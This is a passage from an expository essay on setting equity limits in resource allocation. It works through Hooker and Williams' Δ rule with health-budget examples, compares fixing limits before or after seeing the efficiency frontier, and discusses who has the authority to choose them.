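The sizes of the weights are based as much on precedent as on principle. Before 2022, NICE made an exception for treatments that extended the lives of people near death, accepting a cost of up to about £50,000 per QALY. It set the new weights so that the change would cost the health service about the same overall. A weight of 1.7 raises a £30,000 limit to £51,000, close to the earlier figure. But keeping spending level doesn't show that a QALY for the most severely ill is worth 1.7 others.

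### A rule that changes principle

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, build the limit into the score itself. For two people with benefits u₁ and u₂, they choose a number Δ (delta) and score a plan as

- 2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ if the gap between u₁ and u₂ is at most Δ,
- u₁ + u₂ if the gap is larger.

While the gap is at most Δ, only the worse-off person counts, as under max-min. Once the gap exceeds Δ, the score is the total benefit. The Δ in the first line makes the two formulas give the same score when the gap is exactly Δ. Hooker and Williams had health care in mind, where a patient who is very hard to treat could otherwise use up resources that would do far more for someone else.

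The rule works in the opposite direction from a disparity limit, which rejects plans with a large gap. When the gap is large, this rule treats equality as reducing total benefit too much and switches to maximizing the total. A larger Δ, the gap at which the rule switches, therefore makes it more egalitarian.

Suppose Ann is hard to treat, Ben is easy to treat, and a hospital has three plans. The figures are QALYs.

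| Plan | Ann | Ben | Total | Score if Δ = 7 | Score if Δ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 29 |
| Middle | 9 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| Largest total | 6 | 22 | 28 | 28 | 28 |

At a Δ of 7 the hospital chooses the largest total, and at 9 it chooses equality. The choice changes at 8, the amount of total benefit lost by choosing equality. The middle plan gives Ben six more QALYs than the equal plan and Ann only one fewer. Many people would prefer it to both of the others, but the hospital would not choose it at any Δ.

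This is true of every choice between two people. The score always equals the larger of two quantities, the total and twice the smaller benefit plus Δ. The highest score therefore belongs either to the plan with the largest total or to a plan that does best for the worse-off person. A compromise can tie with one of these but can't beat both. (Proportional fairness, which multiplies the benefits, gives 100, 144 and 132 for the three plans and picks the middle one.)

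The rule is odder still in the eight-programme case, with the districts as the two parties. Funding only A scores 34 as long as Δ is below 34. Funding two programmes in each district saves 19 lives in A and 11 in B, and scores 22 + Δ once Δ is at least 8, so it wins only if Δ exceeds 12. That plan saves just four fewer lives than funding only A, but the score counts A's 19 as if they were 11. A plan that saves 15 lives in A and 11 in B then scores the same, so the agency needs another rule to avoid choosing it and saving four fewer lives than it could with the 19 and 11 plan.

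With more than two parties, everyone within Δ of the worst-off counts as if they were at the worst-off level, and everyone further ahead counts at their actual level of benefit. Compromises then become possible. Hooker and Williams tried this rule on an invented health budget of £3 million with 33 groups of patients, using published cost estimates. The table shows part of the result.

| Δ (QALYs) | Bypass surgery for double or triple vessel disease, groups funded out of 6 | Kidney dialysis, groups funded out of 12 | Average QALYs per person |
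|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 5.02 to 5.55 | 6 | 4 | 7.36 |
| 5.59 | 6 | 5 | 7.20 |
| 5.60 to 13.1 | 0 | 11 | 7.06 |
| 15.5 or more | 1 | 10 | 7.19 |

Raising Δ from 5.59 to 5.60 takes surgery away from 360 heart patients. Most of the money saved goes to dialysis for 19 people, and the rest pays for some transplants, hip replacements and valve operations. Hooker and Williams explain the shift from surgery to dialysis by the poor prospects of kidney patients, which count for more when equity is given more weight.

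Their formula suggests another explanation. The worst-off group, dialysis patients with less than a year to live, has 0.4 QALYs even with treatment. Surgery brings each of the 360 heart patients to 6.0 QALYs, which is 5.6 more. Once Δ reaches 5.6, these patients are within Δ of the worst-off with or without surgery, so operating on them adds nothing to the score. Treating the 19 dialysis patients adds nothing either, since it leaves them at 5.6 QALYs or fewer. The two uses of the money therefore score the same, and the software's choice of dialysis appears arbitrary. This also explains why the average is lower between 5.60 and 15.4 than at the extreme of pure max-min. Hooker and Williams notice the lower average and treat it as a reason to discard that range. They suggest a variant that compares the worst-off first and then the next worst-off, which would give the rule a basis for choosing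 between the two treatments.

Hooker and Williams favor Δ because people can understand it. It is in the same units as the benefit, unlike a multiplier on the worst-off person's share. Officials can compute the allocations for several values of Δ in typical scenarios, ask the parties concerned which allocation they like best or dislike least, and adopt the Δ behind it. They then apply that Δ to every budget, so the parties have to argue about it only once. Hooker and Williams think an acceptable compromise may lie between 5 and 6, where the greatest number of interest groups are close to gaining or losing funding. In that range, a hundredth of a QALY decides whether 360 people get surgery, so an official would be wise to check exactly what changes there before choosing a value. Hooker and Williams say that nobody has yet justified a value of Δ on principle.

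### Before or after seeing the frontier

The heart-patient example is a good reason to show decision-makers the whole frontier. An official who sees only the limit can't know that 5.59 and 5.60 have such different results, or that in the eight-programme case every limit from 18 down to 8 allows the same plan. Kusner and his co-authors recommend reporting results over a range of τ for the same reason. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors go further and reject universal limits, because how much equality is worth pursuing depends on how much else one must give up for it.

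A fixed limit can reduce the total benefit slightly one year and drastically the next. Limiting the gap between A and B to 8 lives reduces the largest possible total by 12%, but the reduction would be 49% if every programme in A saved twice as many lives. Few of the people who agreed to the limit in the first year would have intended such a large loss.

If the agency waits to see the frontier before setting the limit, everyone will already know who gains from each choice. Suppose an official is friendly with the people who run A's third-best programme, which saves eight lives. The agency funds it if the limit is 21 and drops it if the limit is 18. The official can argue for 21 because it saves three more lives in total, and next year, when a friend's programme is in B, can argue for a limit of 8. Each argument would be sound on its own. Choosing the limit in advance prevents this, and it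 also protects B in a year when its share is unpopular.

A frontier can also look more certain than it is. Each point on it depends on estimated benefits, and the estimates for neglected places are often the least reliable. Agencies that publish a frontier should show how far it moves when the estimates change.

The two approaches can be combined. An agency could study frontiers from past years or invented cases, without the names of the districts, and then set both a limit on the gap and the largest loss in total benefit it will accept to meet that limit. For example, it might limit the gap to 8 lives unless this would reduce the total by more than 15% from its maximum, in which case it would choose the smallest gap possible within a 15% loss. In the first year the limit would hold. In the year when A's benefits doubled, the agency would fund three programmes in A and one in B, saving 60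 lives, 12% below the maximum. Only six of those lives would be in B, so an agency that found this too few would also need a floor. But it would have chosen its rule openly and before it knew whose programmes were at stake.

### Who has the authority?

The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe argue in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) that debates about fair algorithms usually skip this question. Under most definitions, a decision-maker is fair if it treats people of equal merit equally, and merit means whatever serves the decision-maker's aim. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would be fair by this standard even if it turned away nearly everyone in a poor district and left them poorer. The definitions also leave out inequality within groups and cover only the one decision, not the rest of people's lives.

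Kasy and Abebe suggest asking how a decision rule affects overall inequality and who gets to choose its aim. One way to approach the second question is to work out whose welfare would have to count most for the rule to be the best choice. If it is the welfare of the people who own the data and the software, adding a disparity limit afterwards still leaves them with the power to choose the aim.

The survey on court rides asked the public to trade off court appearances against equal spending within a fixed budget, and assumed that people who miss court may go to jail. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors mention that judges could instead jail fewer people for missing a date, which might help Vietnamese clients more than any division of $50,000. Neither the respondents nor the public defender can make that choice. The researchers' method also relies on the preferences of "stakeholders" without specifying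 who they are, and taxpayers and people awaiting trial would probably have different preferences.

Agencies often have less legal authority to set limits than people assume. The EEOC says that under Title VII it can issue binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. The four-fifths rule was therefore always guidance, so the agency can plan to withdraw the threshold without a vote in Congress. In England, an expert body chose the severity weights, but ministers agreed, in a trade negotiation, the price range that the weights multiply. The choice of price range probably affects more patients than the choice of weights, and patients had less chance to comment on it.

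An agency could leave the judgement to software. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models as allocators of work among 12 recipients, scoring each on output per unit of cost multiplied by the evenness of its allocations. Most models favoured output, and choosing recipients at random outscored 15 of the 20. Promising a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality made the allocations more even, so whoever wrote the instructions was partly setting the limit. The results don't show how the newer models that have since replaced these would behave.

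In the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a test for health bodies that must refuse some patients, since people will never agree on the principles for doing so. The body should publish its decisions and reasons, rely on reasons that the people affected can recognise as relevant, let them appeal when there is new evidence, and make sure that someone enforces these conditions. The test doesn't determine the limit, but it rules out some ways of setting it. An analyst who sets λ to 0.003 without telling anyone fails the first condition, and so does a vendor whose software contains a limit that its buyers have never seen.

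The level of a limit is mostly a judgement about whose losses matter more, and experts have no special claim to make it. An elected body, or a board that answers to one, is better placed to choose which gap to limit and how much total benefit to give up to close it. Analysts are needed to draw the frontier and to warn about cliffs like the one at 5.60. People in the group that is behind should have a say before the vote, because they are the most likely to know if the listed programmes are the wrong ones.
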